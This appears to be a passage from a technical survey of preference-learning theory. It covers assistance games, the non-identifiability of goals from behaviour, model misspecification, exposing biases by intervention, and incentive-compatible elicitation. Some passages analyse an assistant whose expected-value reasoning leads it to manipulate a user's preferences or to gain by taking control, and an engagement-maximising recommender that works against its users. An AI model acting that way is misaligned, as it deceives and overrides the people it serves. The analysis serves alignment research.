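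Most of the result follows directly from these assumptions. A person who is close to optimal doesn't keep losing noticeable amounts, so by teachability the machine's mistakes must fade. Thompson sampling makes the machine nearly optimal according to its own beliefs, and as those beliefs become accurate, it becomes nearly optimal for the person too. The theorem therefore comes close to assuming that the machine will learn what matters. It doesn't show how a person would correct a machine, or why the correction would be worth the effort.

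The game can reach equilibrium without the machine learning the person's reward. In the office supplies game, a person with θ = 0.1 and a person with θ = 0.4 both make two staples, and the machine makes 90 staples for either. This is the best outcome for both people, so nobody has a reason to act differently, and the machine never learns which person it is helping. If it could later make 60 of each item instead, it would still choose 90 staples, because its average estimate of θ is about 0.22. That is the right choice for the first person, but the second gets 6 points less than they would from 60 of each.

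*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) makes the same objection to the original assistance game. The person and the machine share a single environment, so the ambiguity of inverse reinforcement learning remains. The paper suggests combining the game with several tasks. An equilibrium of the game also isn't necessarily good. For example, the reversed code for paperclips and staples is an equilibrium, even though both players would do better with the natural code.

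A helper that only needs to assist with the task at hand may not need to learn the person's objective. *Achieving Alignment Through Adaptive Play* (Isa, Burden and Ratliff, 2026) proves that a helper can converge to optimal behaviour through repeated interaction without estimating that objective. The helper sees only the other player's actions, not the cost that the two are trying to reduce or the direction in which that cost falls.

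The proof assumes that the slope of the cost function changes gradually and is steep wherever the cost is far above its minimum. The second condition rules out false low points where the players could get stuck. Isa and colleagues report consistent convergence in experiments with people and in a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart. Their method meets the standard of low regret without recovering the preference, but a helper that has never estimated the objective has no reward function to apply to a different task.

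## Proofs for people whose biases are unknown

A learner that knows how a person turns goals into actions can infer the goals from the actions. But people forget, misjudge and give in to temptation, and these failings follow patterns that don't average out as random errors do. Nobody has fully described these patterns, so the learner must use the same behaviour to infer both the person's reward function, which represents what they want, and their *planner*, the rule, rational or not, that turns a reward function into behaviour.

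### Any behaviour fits any goal

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone can't separate a person's preferences from their biases, even if the learner knows the person's environment and what the person would do in every situation. An explanation of this behaviour is a pair of a planner and a reward function, and it fits if applying the planner to the reward function produces the behaviour.

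Their first theorem states that for any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that behaviour when given that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the observed behaviour meets the requirement.

Suppose a tenant takes a nearer flat whenever it costs at most £10.70 extra per minute saved, and otherwise refuses it. Every row of this table explains all of the tenant's choices.

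| Planner | Reward function | Best way to help |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | A minute is worth £10.70 | Pay up to £10.70 a minute |
| Notices only three quarters of the benefit of a shorter commute | A minute is worth £14.27 | Pay up to £14.27 a minute |
| Indifferent: behaves this way whatever the rewards are | Zero for everything | Nothing makes any difference |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the tenant does, 0 for anything else | Copy the tenant |
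| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the tenant does, 0 for anything else | Do anything the tenant wouldn't |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy pairs degenerate. The tenant never makes a mistake under the indifferent and greedy pairs, and makes only mistakes under the anti-greedy pair.

Testing predictions on held-out answers can't show which row is correct, because all five rows predict the same answers. Watching the tenant in more environments doesn't help either, because the indifferent planner can reproduce whatever the tenant does in any new environment. More environments do resolve much of the ambiguity about people who act optimally or by logit choice.

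The learner also cannot guarantee low regret. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a bound that Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 for a related problem. Whatever the learner does, some reward function makes its regret at least half of the largest possible regret. This is because every reward function R has an opposite, −R, and the learner loses under −R whatever it gains under R. Its regrets under the two therefore add up to the gap between the best and worst possible results, so at least one of them must be at least half of that gap. For example, if one of two flats is worth 1 and the other −1, and the assistant doesn't know which is which, the best it can do is toss a coin. Its expected regret is then 1, half of the maximum of 2.

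### Why a preference for simple explanations doesn't help

Results of this kind usually no longer hold once the learner favours simple explanations. A learner that has seen the sun rise every day could expect it not to rise tomorrow, but the simpler hypothesis is that it will. The degenerate pairs look contrived, so a preference for simplicity ought to rule them out.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that favouring simple explanations doesn't rule out the degenerate ones. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Applying the planner to the reward function in any pair that fits reproduces the tenant's behaviour, and the instruction to do so is short, so no fitting pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. But a few lines of code are enough to build each degenerate pair from the behaviour. The greedy pair, for instance,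 needs only a rule that gives 1 point when an action matches the behaviour and a search for the highest score. The degenerate pairs are therefore close to the simplest possible explanations.

A similar argument applies to the opposite of a person's real goals. Putting a minus sign in front of both the correct planner and the correct reward function gives a pair that describes a tenant who wants high rents and long commutes but reliably fails to get them. This pair fits the behaviour exactly as well as the correct one, and its program is only slightly longer or shorter.

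These claims don't all have the same standing.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Every reward function fits every behaviour under some planner | Theorem |
| Some reward function makes the learner's regret at least half of the maximum | Theorem |
| The degenerate pairs are among the simplest that fit | Proved for "reasonable" programming languages |
| A person's goals and their exact opposite are about equally simple | Proved for "reasonable" programming languages |
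| The explanation that people would accept is more complex than the degenerate ones | Conjecture |

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Someone could design a language in which the single character "0" stands for the correct explanation of the tenant, and every other explanation takes millions of characters. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by definition. They call a language reasonable if turning any fitting pair into a degenerate one, or into its opposite, adds at most c to the program's length, for some c that seems small enough. Deciding which languages should count as reasonable is a long-standing open problem.

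The size of c also matters, because the usual way to favour simplicity halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit of length. A difference of only ten bits gives odds of about 1,000 to one, so two explanations that are "about equally simple" can have very different probabilities. But nothing in the argument suggests that the more probable explanation would be the true one, since the presence of a minus sign in an explanation is not a reliable guide to what someone wants.

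Evidence about people makes the conjecture plausible but doesn't prove it. *Anchoring* is the tendency for an irrelevant number to affect how much people will pay. An acceptable explanation of someone's behaviour would have to specify how strongly anchoring affects them and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Behaviour alone also doesn't settle what counts as irrational. Psychologists have found that Americans and Indians explain the same acts differently, and that people disagree about the rational answer to well-known puzzles about risk. An explanation that people would accept therefore contains information about their standards as well as about the person they are judging.

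Other measures of simplicity don't obviously do better. Counting a program's running time leaves the indifferent pair as simple as before. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but a learner could then use the indifferent pair in some situations and the greedy pair in the rest.

### Evidence from outside the behaviour

The AI researcher Paul Christiano reached a similar conclusion without a formal proof in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, an essay republished in 2018. Christiano imagines a learner that has a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and that must produce any reasonable account of what the person wants. Even this easy version is unsolved, Christiano argues, because it requires a model of mistakes. A machine that perfectly predicts someone's behaviour,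 mistakes included, can do as well as that person, but to do better it has to identify which parts of the behaviour are mistakes.

People nevertheless judge one another's goals and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observing behaviour. They call these *normative assumptions* and suggest looking for the smallest sufficient set.

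Suppose the assistant assumes that the tenant would rather pay less for the same flat. Even this weak assumption rules out the indifferent pair, the anti-greedy pair and the tenant who secretly wants high rents. The greedy pair remains possible because it gives a point to any choice the tenant makes, including the cheaper flat. Both £10.70 and £14.27 also remain possible. Working out the direction of someone's preferences requires much weaker assumptions than working out their strength. To choose between the two figures, the assistant needs to know how much of the benefit of a shorter commute the tenant overlooks.

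The assistant could ask the tenant. If the tenant says "I always forget how tiring the journey is", that seems to support £14.27. But speech is also behaviour, so the first theorem applies to it, and for any reward function, some planner produces both the tenant's choices and remarks. The remark is evidence only if the assistant assumes that people are usually right about their own mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that this assumption is safe. People have blind spots about their own biases, the order of questions can change how they describe their values, and some participants in a study of risky choices changed their minds about what was rational after hearing an argument. These findings show that self-reports are fallible, but not that they are worthless. A learner could give them limited weight, although that weight would be another assumption.

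A learner might also look at how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who holds a strong hand at poker against Bob, who is betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and think her cards are probably better, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and take his confidence as a sign that he will win. These opposite goals both lead her to call. If Alice were a computer program, reading the code would show whether she was estimating her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. But this works only if the parts of the program do what their names suggest, and the parts of a human brain don't come with names that describe what they do.

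The wrong assumption can also give the learner an incentive to change the person. Suppose the best flat is worth 50 points to the tenant and another is worth 49.9. The assistant could persuade the tenant to adore the worse flat. It assigns a 99 per cent probability to this being manipulation, which would leave the flat's true value at 49.9, and a 1 per cent probability to the new enthusiasm being genuine and worth 100. The expected value of persuasion is 50.4, so an assistant that maximises expected value manipulates the tenant. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that the incentive is stronger when the person is irrational, because the assistant can then gain simply by taking over.

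### Decisions under uncertainty

A more common reply is to restrict the biases that the learner considers. The learner can correct for a known bias, such as discounting the future too steeply or ignoring certain facts. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) proves that restricting the biases can be enough to recover preferences exactly.

Their example is an emergency doctor who must decide whether to treat patients for a heart attack. Let c be the loss from treating someone who isn't having one, and 1 − c the loss from failing to treat someone who is. A doctor who minimises expected loss treats a patient whenever the probability of a heart attack is at least c. The learner calculates this probability for each past patient and looks for the threshold at which the doctor starts to treat.

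If every case were clear, this would reveal nothing, since any doctor treats a certain heart attack and sends a healthy patient home. Laidlaw and Russell prove that without uncertainty no method can find c, however many decisions it sees. With uncertainty, the learner gets within ε of c with probability 1 − δ after

ln(2/δ) / (pε)

decisions, where p measures how many cases fall close to the threshold. If patients' probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then p is 1, and 74 decisions are enough to find c to within 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence. If cases near the threshold are only a tenth as common, it takes 738. Laidlaw and Russell also prove that no method can do better by more than a constant factor.

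The same formula holds for a doctor who isn't optimal, as long as the learner knows how the doctor departs from optimal. Suppose the doctor looks only at blood pressure and heart rate. A patient has a 30 per cent chance of a heart attack given all the evidence, but only a 10 per cent chance given those two readings, and the doctor sends the patient home. If c is actually 0.2, a learner that assumes the doctor used all the evidence will wrongly conclude that c is above 0.3, while one that knows which readings the doctor used will correctly conclude only that c is above 0.1.

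The learner can sometimes succeed even if it doesn't know which evidence the doctor ignored. It must then infer both c and the evidence the doctor used from the same decisions. The number of decisions it needs grows with 1/ε², so halving the error can take four times as many. There is also a further condition, which is roughly that if some other set of evidence nearly reproduces the doctor's decisions at the true value of c, it must also nearly reproduce the decisions the doctor would make at other values. Laidlaw and Russell admit that this condition isn't intuitive, but they give a case in which c can't be found without it.

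These results rest on strong assumptions about the planner, so they don't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann. The doctor must choose the best rule for the evidence they use, and a correct decision must always be better than a wrong one. This second assumption excludes the doctor who wants patients to die and keeps saving them by mistake. The learner must also know how likely a heart attack is given any evidence. Finally, the doctor must minimise expected cost, which people often don't do. A doctor who reacts to a 10 per cent risk as if it were 20 per cent will seem to care more about missed heart attacks than they do.

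Assuming that the doctor is nearly optimal isn't enough to determine c exactly. A doctor who treats patients from a probability of 0.32 upwards loses very little whether the true c is 0.30 or 0.34. Both values are consistent with the assumption, so the uncertainty about c never disappears. A specific bias can therefore be easier to correct for than a small but unspecified one.

### How wrong the model may be

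No model of human behaviour is exactly right, so it matters how much error the inference can tolerate. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) work this out for the standard models. They assume that a learner has unlimited data and finds a reward function that would produce the observed behaviour if its model of the person were correct. The model is robust to an error if this reward function is always equivalent to the true one. Equivalence can mean that both reward functions make the same behaviour best or, more strictly, that they rank all possible ways of behaving in the same order.

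| Learner's model | Finds the best behaviour despite | Finds the full ranking despite |
|---|---|---|
| The person always acts optimally | No error at all | No error at all |
| Logit choice over long-run values | Any error that leaves the best actions the most likely | A wrong β only |
| Logit-like choice by a person who also values variety | No simple description | A wrong weight on variety only |

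Suppose a tenant likes cycling to work best, then the bus, then the train. Out of habit, the tenant cycles on 50 per cent of days, takes the train on 30 per cent and the bus on 20 per cent. A learner that assumes logit choice will correctly infer that cycling is best but wrongly rank the train above the bus, so it will give bad advice when the bicycle is being repaired. If the tenant always means to cycle but takes the bus on 60 per cent of days, the learner will wrongly infer that the bus is best.

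Assuming logit choice is therefore much safer than assuming optimality. It tolerates a good deal of systematic bias, as long as the person usually does the right thing in each situation. But people are most likely to need help in the situations where they usually do the wrong thing. Requiring the reward function to have a particular form, such as a weighted sum of features, makes little difference to these results.

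The learner must also know how much the person discounts the future and what the person's actions lead to. Skalse and Abate prove that almost any natural model fails if either is wrong. Their later work, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proves that, contrary to their earlier expectation, a nearly correct discount factor doesn't guarantee a nearly correct reward function. On a scale where a reward function and its opposite are 1 apart, an arbitrarily small error in the discount factor can put the learned reward function about 0.5 from the truth, which makes the two almost unrelated. Potential shaping is again the cause. Real people probably don't have a single discount factor, since many studies find that they discount the near future more steeply than the distant future.

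The same paper proves that a tiny change in behaviour can lead to a large error in the inferred reward function under any model in which behaviour varies smoothly with rewards, but the proof relies on people who are almost indifferent between their options. Someone who very slightly prefers buses to trains behaves almost exactly like someone with the opposite preference, so a small disturbance can make the learner confuse them. The problem may not arise for people with strong preferences. All these results also describe worst cases, so they don't show how often a learner would make large errors in practice. The paper also reviews experiments by Chan and colleagues, in which wrong models of behaviour did produce large errors, but better models reduced them.

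### Judging by reward or by regret

A learner that asks people to compare short clips of behaviour also relies on a model of how they answer. Most such learners assume that people prefer the clip with the larger total reward. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* proposes that people instead prefer the clip that shows better decisions. When actions have predictable results, it measures this by the *regret* of a clip:

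regret = best value available at the start − (rewards during the clip + best value available at the end).

The paper illustrates the difference with two clips of a car near a brick wall. In one, the car drives towards the wall at high speed, but the clip ends before the crash. In the other, the car escapes from an almost certain crash with only a scrape. Suppose the penalty is 100 points for a crash and 5 for a scrape.

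| Clip | Best value at the start | Rewards during the clip | Best value at the end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heading for the wall | 0 | 0 | −100 | 100 |
| Escaping with a scrape | −5 | −5 | 0 | 0 |

A person who judges by reward prefers the first clip, because nothing bad has happened yet, while one who judges by regret prefers the second, as most people probably would. If a learner is designed to treat answers as judgments of reward, it may infer from a preference for the second clip that the person likes scrapes.

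The paper proves that answers based on regret, given for every possible pair of clips, determine the best behaviour, with or without random errors. Answers based on reward can fail to do so. Suppose a traveller loses 1 point per step until arriving. Adding 2 points to every step changes no comparison between clips of equal length, but the traveller now gains a point per step and does best by never arriving. If each clip shows only one step, reward-based answers also can't be used to infer how much the person discounts the future.

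A person who judges by regret also reveals which action is better in the earlier choice between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble with even odds of losing 10 or winning an unknown amount. For this to work, the regret formula has to leave out luck and count only the decision. If the win is above 10, the gamble is the right action, and the person prefers both of its outcomes to the safe one, even the loss. If the win is below 10, they prefer the safe outcome to both.

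That is a lot to ask of people. They must recognise the best decision when they see it, which is harder in areas they know little about, and they must prefer a sensible gamble that lost to a foolish one that won. The paper suggests that people can judge by the decision or by the outcome, and that training or the design of the questions may influence which they choose. In its data, regret predicted volunteers' answers better than reward did. But the identifiability theorem covers only people who answer by regret, so relying on it to recover a person's goals requires knowing how that person judges.

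### Exposing a bias by intervention

If a learner can't detect a bias by watching, it might be able to provoke it. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies when this works. A user repeatedly chooses between options that succeed at unknown rates. The user perceives the results with a bias, but updates their beliefs correctly on what they perceive. The learner sees which options the user chooses, but not the results or how the user perceives them.

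A *static* bias distorts results in the same way every time. For example, a tenant with four routes to work might remember 75 per cent of punctual arrivals correctly, but also remember 15 per cent of late ones as punctual.

| Route | Actually on time | Remembered as on time |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 27% |
| B | 50% | 45% |
| C | 60% | 51% |
| D | 35% | 36% |

An unbiased tenant could live in another city, where the routes really are on time at the rates in the last column. If both tenants start with the same beliefs and choose in the same way, they collect the same kind of memories, form the same beliefs and make the same choices with the same probabilities. Biechy and colleagues prove that no amount of watching can tell the two tenants apart. In their simulations, classifiers trained on thousands of choice records did no better than guessing.

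This bias does little harm because it leaves the routes in the right order. But if the tenant remembers 30 per cent of punctual arrivals and 80 per cent of late ones as punctual, the remembered rates become 70, 55, 50 and 62.5 per cent, and the tenant comes to favour route A, which is the worst. The tenant then looks to the learner like an unbiased person who has found the best route. The learner could detect the mistake from the transport company's punctuality records. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it applies only to a learner that can't see the results.

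*Confirmation bias* depends on what the user already believes. In this model, users always register a success, but the more they trust an option, the more likely they are to see its failures as successes. Biechy and colleagues prove that such a user can keep choosing an inferior option forever. As trust grows, the chance of registering a failure shrinks so quickly that the user may never register one. The proof also requires the user not to start out too hopeful about the alternatives, because occasional optimism would lead them to switch. In one simulation, biased users lost 17 times as much as unbiased ones over 1,000 rounds.

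The learner can use the same stubbornness to detect the bias. If it makes the trusted option fail repeatedly, a biased user keeps choosing that option after an unbiased user would have given up on it. Biechy and colleagues prove that a limited number of forced failures can distinguish the two types of user to any desired accuracy, provided the user already trusts the option enough.

| Bias | Watching choices | Forcing failures |
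|---|---|---|
| Static, never mistakes a failure for a success | Can't identify it | Can't identify it |
| Static, sometimes mistakes a failure for a success | Can't identify it | Reveals something, but nobody has proved how much |
| Confirmation bias | Open | Identifies it if trust is high enough |

Forced failures are useless in the first row because both kinds of user register them correctly. For the second row, it is also unknown which interventions would work best.

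The test is hard on users because it makes them fail repeatedly. For the case that Biechy and colleagues simulated, the proof guarantees a result after 260 forced failures, but 16 were enough when the learner also dictated which option the user chose. When users chose freely, the test took 27 rounds, but an unbiased user had only about 10 failures because the failures stopped once they switched to something else. The simulated bias was so extreme that, at the start of the test, a biased user would register only about one failure in 3,600. Weaker biases were harder to detect, and some combinations showed no clear separation within 600 rounds.

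Biechy and colleagues say that even 16 failures in a row would be far too disruptive for real use, and that systems should never fabricate results. They recommend low-stakes tests that use genuine counter-evidence and have the user's consent. Detecting a bias doesn't correct it. The proof also considers only two kinds of user, while a real tenant might stick with a failing route because they enjoy the walk. A tenant who has agreed to be tested may also dismiss a run of delays as part of the test, which would make an unbiased person look biased.

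## Proofs for people who answer strategically

The errors considered so far were unintentional, but a person can also give a false answer on purpose to influence what the learner does. Such a *strategic answer* may not look like noise, because the person can answer every question exactly as someone with different preferences would. A method is *incentive compatible* if the person gains nothing, or almost nothing, by answering untruthfully.

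Economists meet this problem in laboratory experiments, where they pay subjects according to their choices so that the subjects take the questions seriously. A learner that adapts its questions needs far fewer of them, but its later offers then depend on the subject's earlier answers. Echenique and Prasad (2019) show in *Incentive Compatible Active Learning* that this gives people a motive to mislead the learner, even when only one person is involved.

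### Early answers that improve later offers

Suppose an experimenter wants to know how likely a subject thinks it is to rain tomorrow. The subject puts the probability at 0.3 and cares only about expected winnings. In each of two rounds, the subject spends £1 on either rain tickets or dry tickets, which pay £1 each if their forecast is right. In the first round every ticket costs £1. To find out how strongly the subject favours the kind they bought, the experimenter then raises its price to £1.33 and cuts the price of the other kind to 67p. A coin toss decides which round pays out.

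| | First round | Second round | Expected winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 1 dry ticket, worth £0.70 | 0.75 dry tickets, worth £0.525 | £0.6125 |
| Strategic | 1 rain ticket, worth £0.30 | 1.5 dry tickets, worth £1.05 | £0.675 |

The subject loses 40p of value by buying the wrong ticket in the first round but gains 52.5p in the second. This strategy is profitable for anyone who puts the probability of rain between 0.2 and 0.5. Below 0.2, the first-round loss exceeds the second-round gain. If the experimenter paid only for the second round, lying would be profitable for everyone except a subject who thought rain and dry weather equally likely.

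The two strategic choices are consistent with each other. From them, the experimenter would infer that the subject considers rain more likely than not, but less than twice as likely as dry weather. That puts the probability between 0.5 and 0.67, while the true figure is 0.3.

### A price list that rewards overstatement

Economists often measure attitudes to risk with a *price list*. The subject chooses between a gamble, say a coin toss for £1 or nothing, and a sure amount that rises from one question to the next. The amount at which the subject switches to the sure payment shows what the gamble is worth to them. To save questions, the experimenter can stop as soon as the subject switches, then carry out one of the choices made so far.

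This rewards subjects for overstating the gamble's value. Suppose the gamble is worth 25p to the subject. Stopping at 25p yields either the gamble or 25p, which are equally good, whereas waiting until 30p yields either the gamble or 30p, and 30p is better. But waiting too long works against the subject, because a longer list makes the last choice less likely to be the one that counts.

The experimenter may still be able to work out the truth. Echenique and Prasad assume that the subject's utility from x pounds is x^σ, where a lower σ means more aversion to risk. If the last choice counts with probability p(x), the subject picks the stopping point x that maximises

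p(x)·x^σ + (1 − p(x))·½.

The best stopping point rises with σ, so each stopping point corresponds to a different σ, and the experimenter can infer the true value from the overstated one. But this depends on how fast p(x) falls. The table compares two payment rules, assuming that the list rises a penny at a time.

| σ | True value of the gamble | Subject stops at, if p(x) = 1 − x | Subject stops at, if each choice made so far is equally likely to count |
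|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6p | 40p | 20p |
| 0.5 | 25p | 59p | £1 |
| 1 | 50p | 75p | £1 |

Under the first rule, a subject who stops at 59p reveals a true value of 25p. Under the second rule, which is usual in experiments, everyone with σ of 0.5 or more waits until the end of the list, so the experimenter can't tell them apart.

Echenique and Prasad prove that inversion works for a list of separate amounts if the probability that an amount counts drops steeply enough at each step. A subject whose true value is on the list then overstates it by exactly one step. For a list of ten equally spaced amounts, their condition requires each probability to be less than a twentieth of the one before, so the fifth amount would count less than once in 160,000. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since the gentler rule in the table also works.

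Inversion also gives the wrong value for honest subjects, because the experimenter assumes that the subject has worked out the best lie. If an honest subject stops at their true value of 25p under the first rule, the experimenter concludes that the gamble is worth about half a penny to them.

### Paying for one random question

When the questions are fixed in advance, a simpler remedy is to ask all of them, then draw one at random and carry out the subject's answer. Azrieli, Chambers and Healy (2018) prove in *Incentives in Experiments* that this is essentially the only incentive-compatible way to pay people who satisfy *monotonicity*. A person satisfies monotonicity if they prefer one plan to another whenever its result is at least as good whichever question is drawn, and better for at least one question.

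A subject's answer to question 7 affects the payment only if the experimenter draws question 7, and in that case a false answer gives the subject something they like less.

Rewarding every answer can fail because one reward can change how much a person wants another. Healy's *ExpEcon Methods* repeats an example from the statistician Leonard Savage, in which a hot man ranks a swim above a shower and a shower above a glass of beer. Once he has had the swim, his choice between the shower and the beer no longer reveals how he originally ranked them.

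Monotonicity can fail. Suppose someone prefers an even chance of $3 or nothing to a sure $1, but prefers a sure $2 to the gamble. Answering both questions truthfully leaves a 25 per cent chance of getting nothing. Falsely choosing the $1 removes that chance, so a person who especially dislikes the risk may prefer to answer falsely. How the questions are displayed also matters. *Separated Decisions* reports that showing the rows of a price list in random order on separate screens restores incentive compatibility, although more subjects then appear to switch back and forth.

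The argument for random payment fails when the questions adapt, because an answer then also affects which other questions the experimenter can draw for payment. Healy gives a minimal example in which a subject chooses from a, b and c, then from the two that remain. A subject who prefers a to b and b to c would truthfully pick a, then b. If both choices are equally likely to count, picking b and then a gives the same even chance of getting a or b, so the subject has no reason to tell the truth. If the second choice is more likely to count, lying is better because it makes the subject more likely to get a.

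The loss is much larger in a binary search. Suppose the possible sure amounts are £1 to £7, and the gamble is worth £3 to a subject who values money in proportion to its amount. A truthful subject is offered £4, £2 and £3, and takes £4, the gamble and £3, worth an average of £3.33. A subject who pretends that the gamble is worth £5 is offered £4, £6 and £5, and takes the gamble, £6 and £5, worth an average of £4.67.

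Healy's solution adapts the questions but not the payment. For the tenant with the £10.70 figure, the full list might cover prices of £1, £2 and so on up to £15 per minute saved. Bisection needs only four of these questions to place the figure between £10 and £11, which implies a yes to every price up to £10 and a no to the rest. The experimenter then draws one of the 15 prices and carries out the implied answer. A tenant who understates the figure risks missing a good deal at £9 or £10, and one who overstates it risks paying £11 or £12 for something worth £10.70. Because the draw doesn't depend on the answers, the tenant again does best by answering truthfully.

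This solution requires the experimenter to be able to carry out choices from questions that were never asked. It also magnifies mistakes, since one mistaken no at £8 implies a no at all eight prices from £8 upwards. Healy knows of only one researcher, Ian Krajbich, who has used the method.

### Truthful searches with few questions

Echenique and Prasad restore truthfulness differently, by making payment depend on where the search ends. In their version of binary search, the subject receives the final sure amount with a probability that depends only on that amount, not on the offers that led to it, and otherwise receives the gamble. The search therefore needs on the order of log(1/ε) questions to reach an error of ε, while the rising list needs on the order of 1/ε.

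However, the subject still overstates, and the experimenter has to correct for it. The probabilities also still fall steeply. With 100 amounts, each must be less than 1/200 as likely to count as the one before, so most subjects have almost nothing at stake when they choose where to stop.

When more than one number is unknown, the learner can get exact truthfulness by searching exhaustively. It first matches each candidate preference with an outcome, so that people like an outcome better the closer its candidate is to their own preference. For linear utilities, this outcome is the profile of length one in the direction of the weights. The learner then asks the person to compare the current winner with each new outcome and gives them the final winner, so a lie can only discard an outcome they prefer.

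But the number of candidates grows exponentially with the number of attributes. With six attributes and an error of 0.05, it is on the order of 20⁵, or 3.2 million.

Beliefs have more structure, which allows a much faster method. With n possible events, an experimenter could simply run a separate binary search for each one, offering subjects a choice between a sure amount and a prize of £1 if the event happens. This takes on the order of n log(n/ε) questions. But if the last answer decides the payment, subjects will claim to be nearly certain of the last event until they are offered a sure amount close to £1, then take it. They would do this almost regardless of what they believe, so the experimenter can't infer their true beliefs from their answers.

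The better method uses the *spherical scoring rule*, which pays a person who reports the probabilities β₁, …, βₙ the amount

βᵢ / √(β₁² + … + βₙ²)

if event i happens. A person's expected payment is highest when the report matches their belief. Someone who believes that the probability of rain is 0.3 expects 76.2p if they report 0.3, but 75.2p if they report 0.2 and 70.7p if they report 0.5.

The learner infers these probabilities from the subject's choices instead of asking for them directly. It keeps the set of beliefs that fit the choices so far, picks two that differ in a randomly chosen direction, and offers the subject a choice between the payments the rule assigns to each. Each choice eliminates part of the set. At the end, the learner pays out the subject's last choice.

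Truth is nearly optimal because every offer is a payment under the same rule. No offer can be better than the one that matches the subject's real belief, and truthful answers lead to offers very close to it. Echenique and Prasad prove that, with high probability, the error is at most ε and no strategy gains more than τ after on the order of

n^(3/2) log n · max(log(n/ε), log(1/τ))

questions. Compared with the simple method, truthfulness costs a factor of roughly √n log n, or about seven for ten events if constants are ignored. A subject who does look for the most profitable lie still ends up with a report within ε of the truth.

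The guarantee requires subjects who value money in proportion to its amount and an experimenter who can observe which event happens. The incentive to avoid small misreports is also weak. In the rain example, reporting 0.2 instead of 0.3 costs the subject only a penny.

### Learning one fact and nothing else

A learner may need only part of a person's preference, such as a shortlist. In *Identifiable Preference Types and Optimal Menu-Choice Experiments*, Kumar (2026) works out which parts the learner can elicit truthfully without learning anything more. Kumar groups all possible rankings into *types*, with two rankings in the same type if the learner doesn't need to tell them apart. Kumar then asks whether the learner can find menus where people's favourites reveal their type but nothing else.

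An earlier theorem by Azrieli and others shows that suitable menus exist exactly when the learner can design a randomised reward under which telling the truth is at least as good as any lie for every random draw, and each lie does worse than the truth for at least one draw.

Kumar proves that two conditions are necessary and sufficient. First, repeated swaps of neighbouring options must be able to turn any ranking into any other of the same type without leaving that type. Second, the boundaries between types must satisfy *face consistency*, which reflects the fact that a menu can't reveal one comparison without revealing certain others.

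Suppose a tenant ranks three flats and the option of staying put. An assistant can elicit the tenant's favourite acceptable flat by offering all four options at once. It can also elicit the set of all acceptable flats by asking the tenant to compare each one with staying put, but it can't elicit exactly the best two.

To see why, take a tenant who likes flat A best and finds all three acceptable. The assistant must find out whether B or C comes second, so its menu has to include B and C but leave out A, which the tenant would otherwise pick. But if the assistant shows the same menu to a tenant whose best two are B and C, it learns which of them that tenant prefers, which it wasn't supposed to learn. The same problem arises for the best k out of m products whenever k is more than 1 and less than m.

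An assistant that doesn't mind learning the full ranking can read the best two off it. The standard of truthfulness is also strict, because it requires a truthful answer to be at least as good as any other after every possible draw. If the tenant cares only about probabilities and trusts the assistant to draw fairly, the assistant could ask for the best two and give the tenant one of them at random. If the tenant left out a name, staying put would take its place in the draw. Naming the true best two would then give the tenant the best available odds.

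### Steering an algorithm that maximises engagement

All these methods are designed to find out what the person prefers. A recommendation algorithm may instead be designed to keep people watching or listening, and its users may have to act strategically to get what they want. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models users who decide deliberately whether to open an item but decide impulsively how long to stay with it.

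Suppose someone wants calm music while working, but a favourite singer distracts them and keeps them listening twice as long. The listener values a calm session at 5 points and a session with the singer at 4. The algorithm earns more from the longer sessions, so it will keep recommending the singer unless the listener refuses often enough.

A refusal costs 4 points now and gains 1 point in every later session. If the listener discounts each future session by a factor γ, refusing pays when 5γ is greater than 4. Shirali expresses this as a planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which must be longer than

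r(calm) / (r(calm) − r(singer)),

where r is the value of each option. In this case the critical horizon is 5 sessions. If calm music were worth only 4.2 points, it would be 21. Listeners who look further ahead than this lose a fixed amount while they teach the algorithm. Those who don't will accept the singer every time, and their losses grow without limit.

The critical horizon matters only when other users make the algorithm more likely to recommend the singer. If enough users prefer calm music and would refuse the singer, the algorithm recommends calm music from the start.

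A small button that lets users signal disinterest can make steering easier, even if pressing it is a nuisance. Let c be the cost of pressing it, and let ρ be the time the listener spends on a calm session divided by the time they spend on one with the singer. The critical horizon then becomes

(r(calm) − ρ·r(singer) + c) / (r(calm) − r(singer)).

With ρ = 0.5 and c = 0.5, it falls from 5 sessions to 3.5. The button helps because the listener can send the message without giving up the singer altogether. They press it and accept the singer just under half the time, which is too rarely for the singer to be worth recommending.

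Shirali assumes that users know what each item is worth to them and that the algorithm knows how users of each type behave. An algorithm without this knowledge might conclude from a strategic refusal that the listener dislikes the singer. Shirali also cites studies that found real users steering recommendations in similar ways.

### Several principals

Strategic answers cause more damage when a learner combines several people's preferences. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback*, a standard way of training chatbots, fits a reward function to many people's comparisons. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) show in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* how one person can exploit this method.

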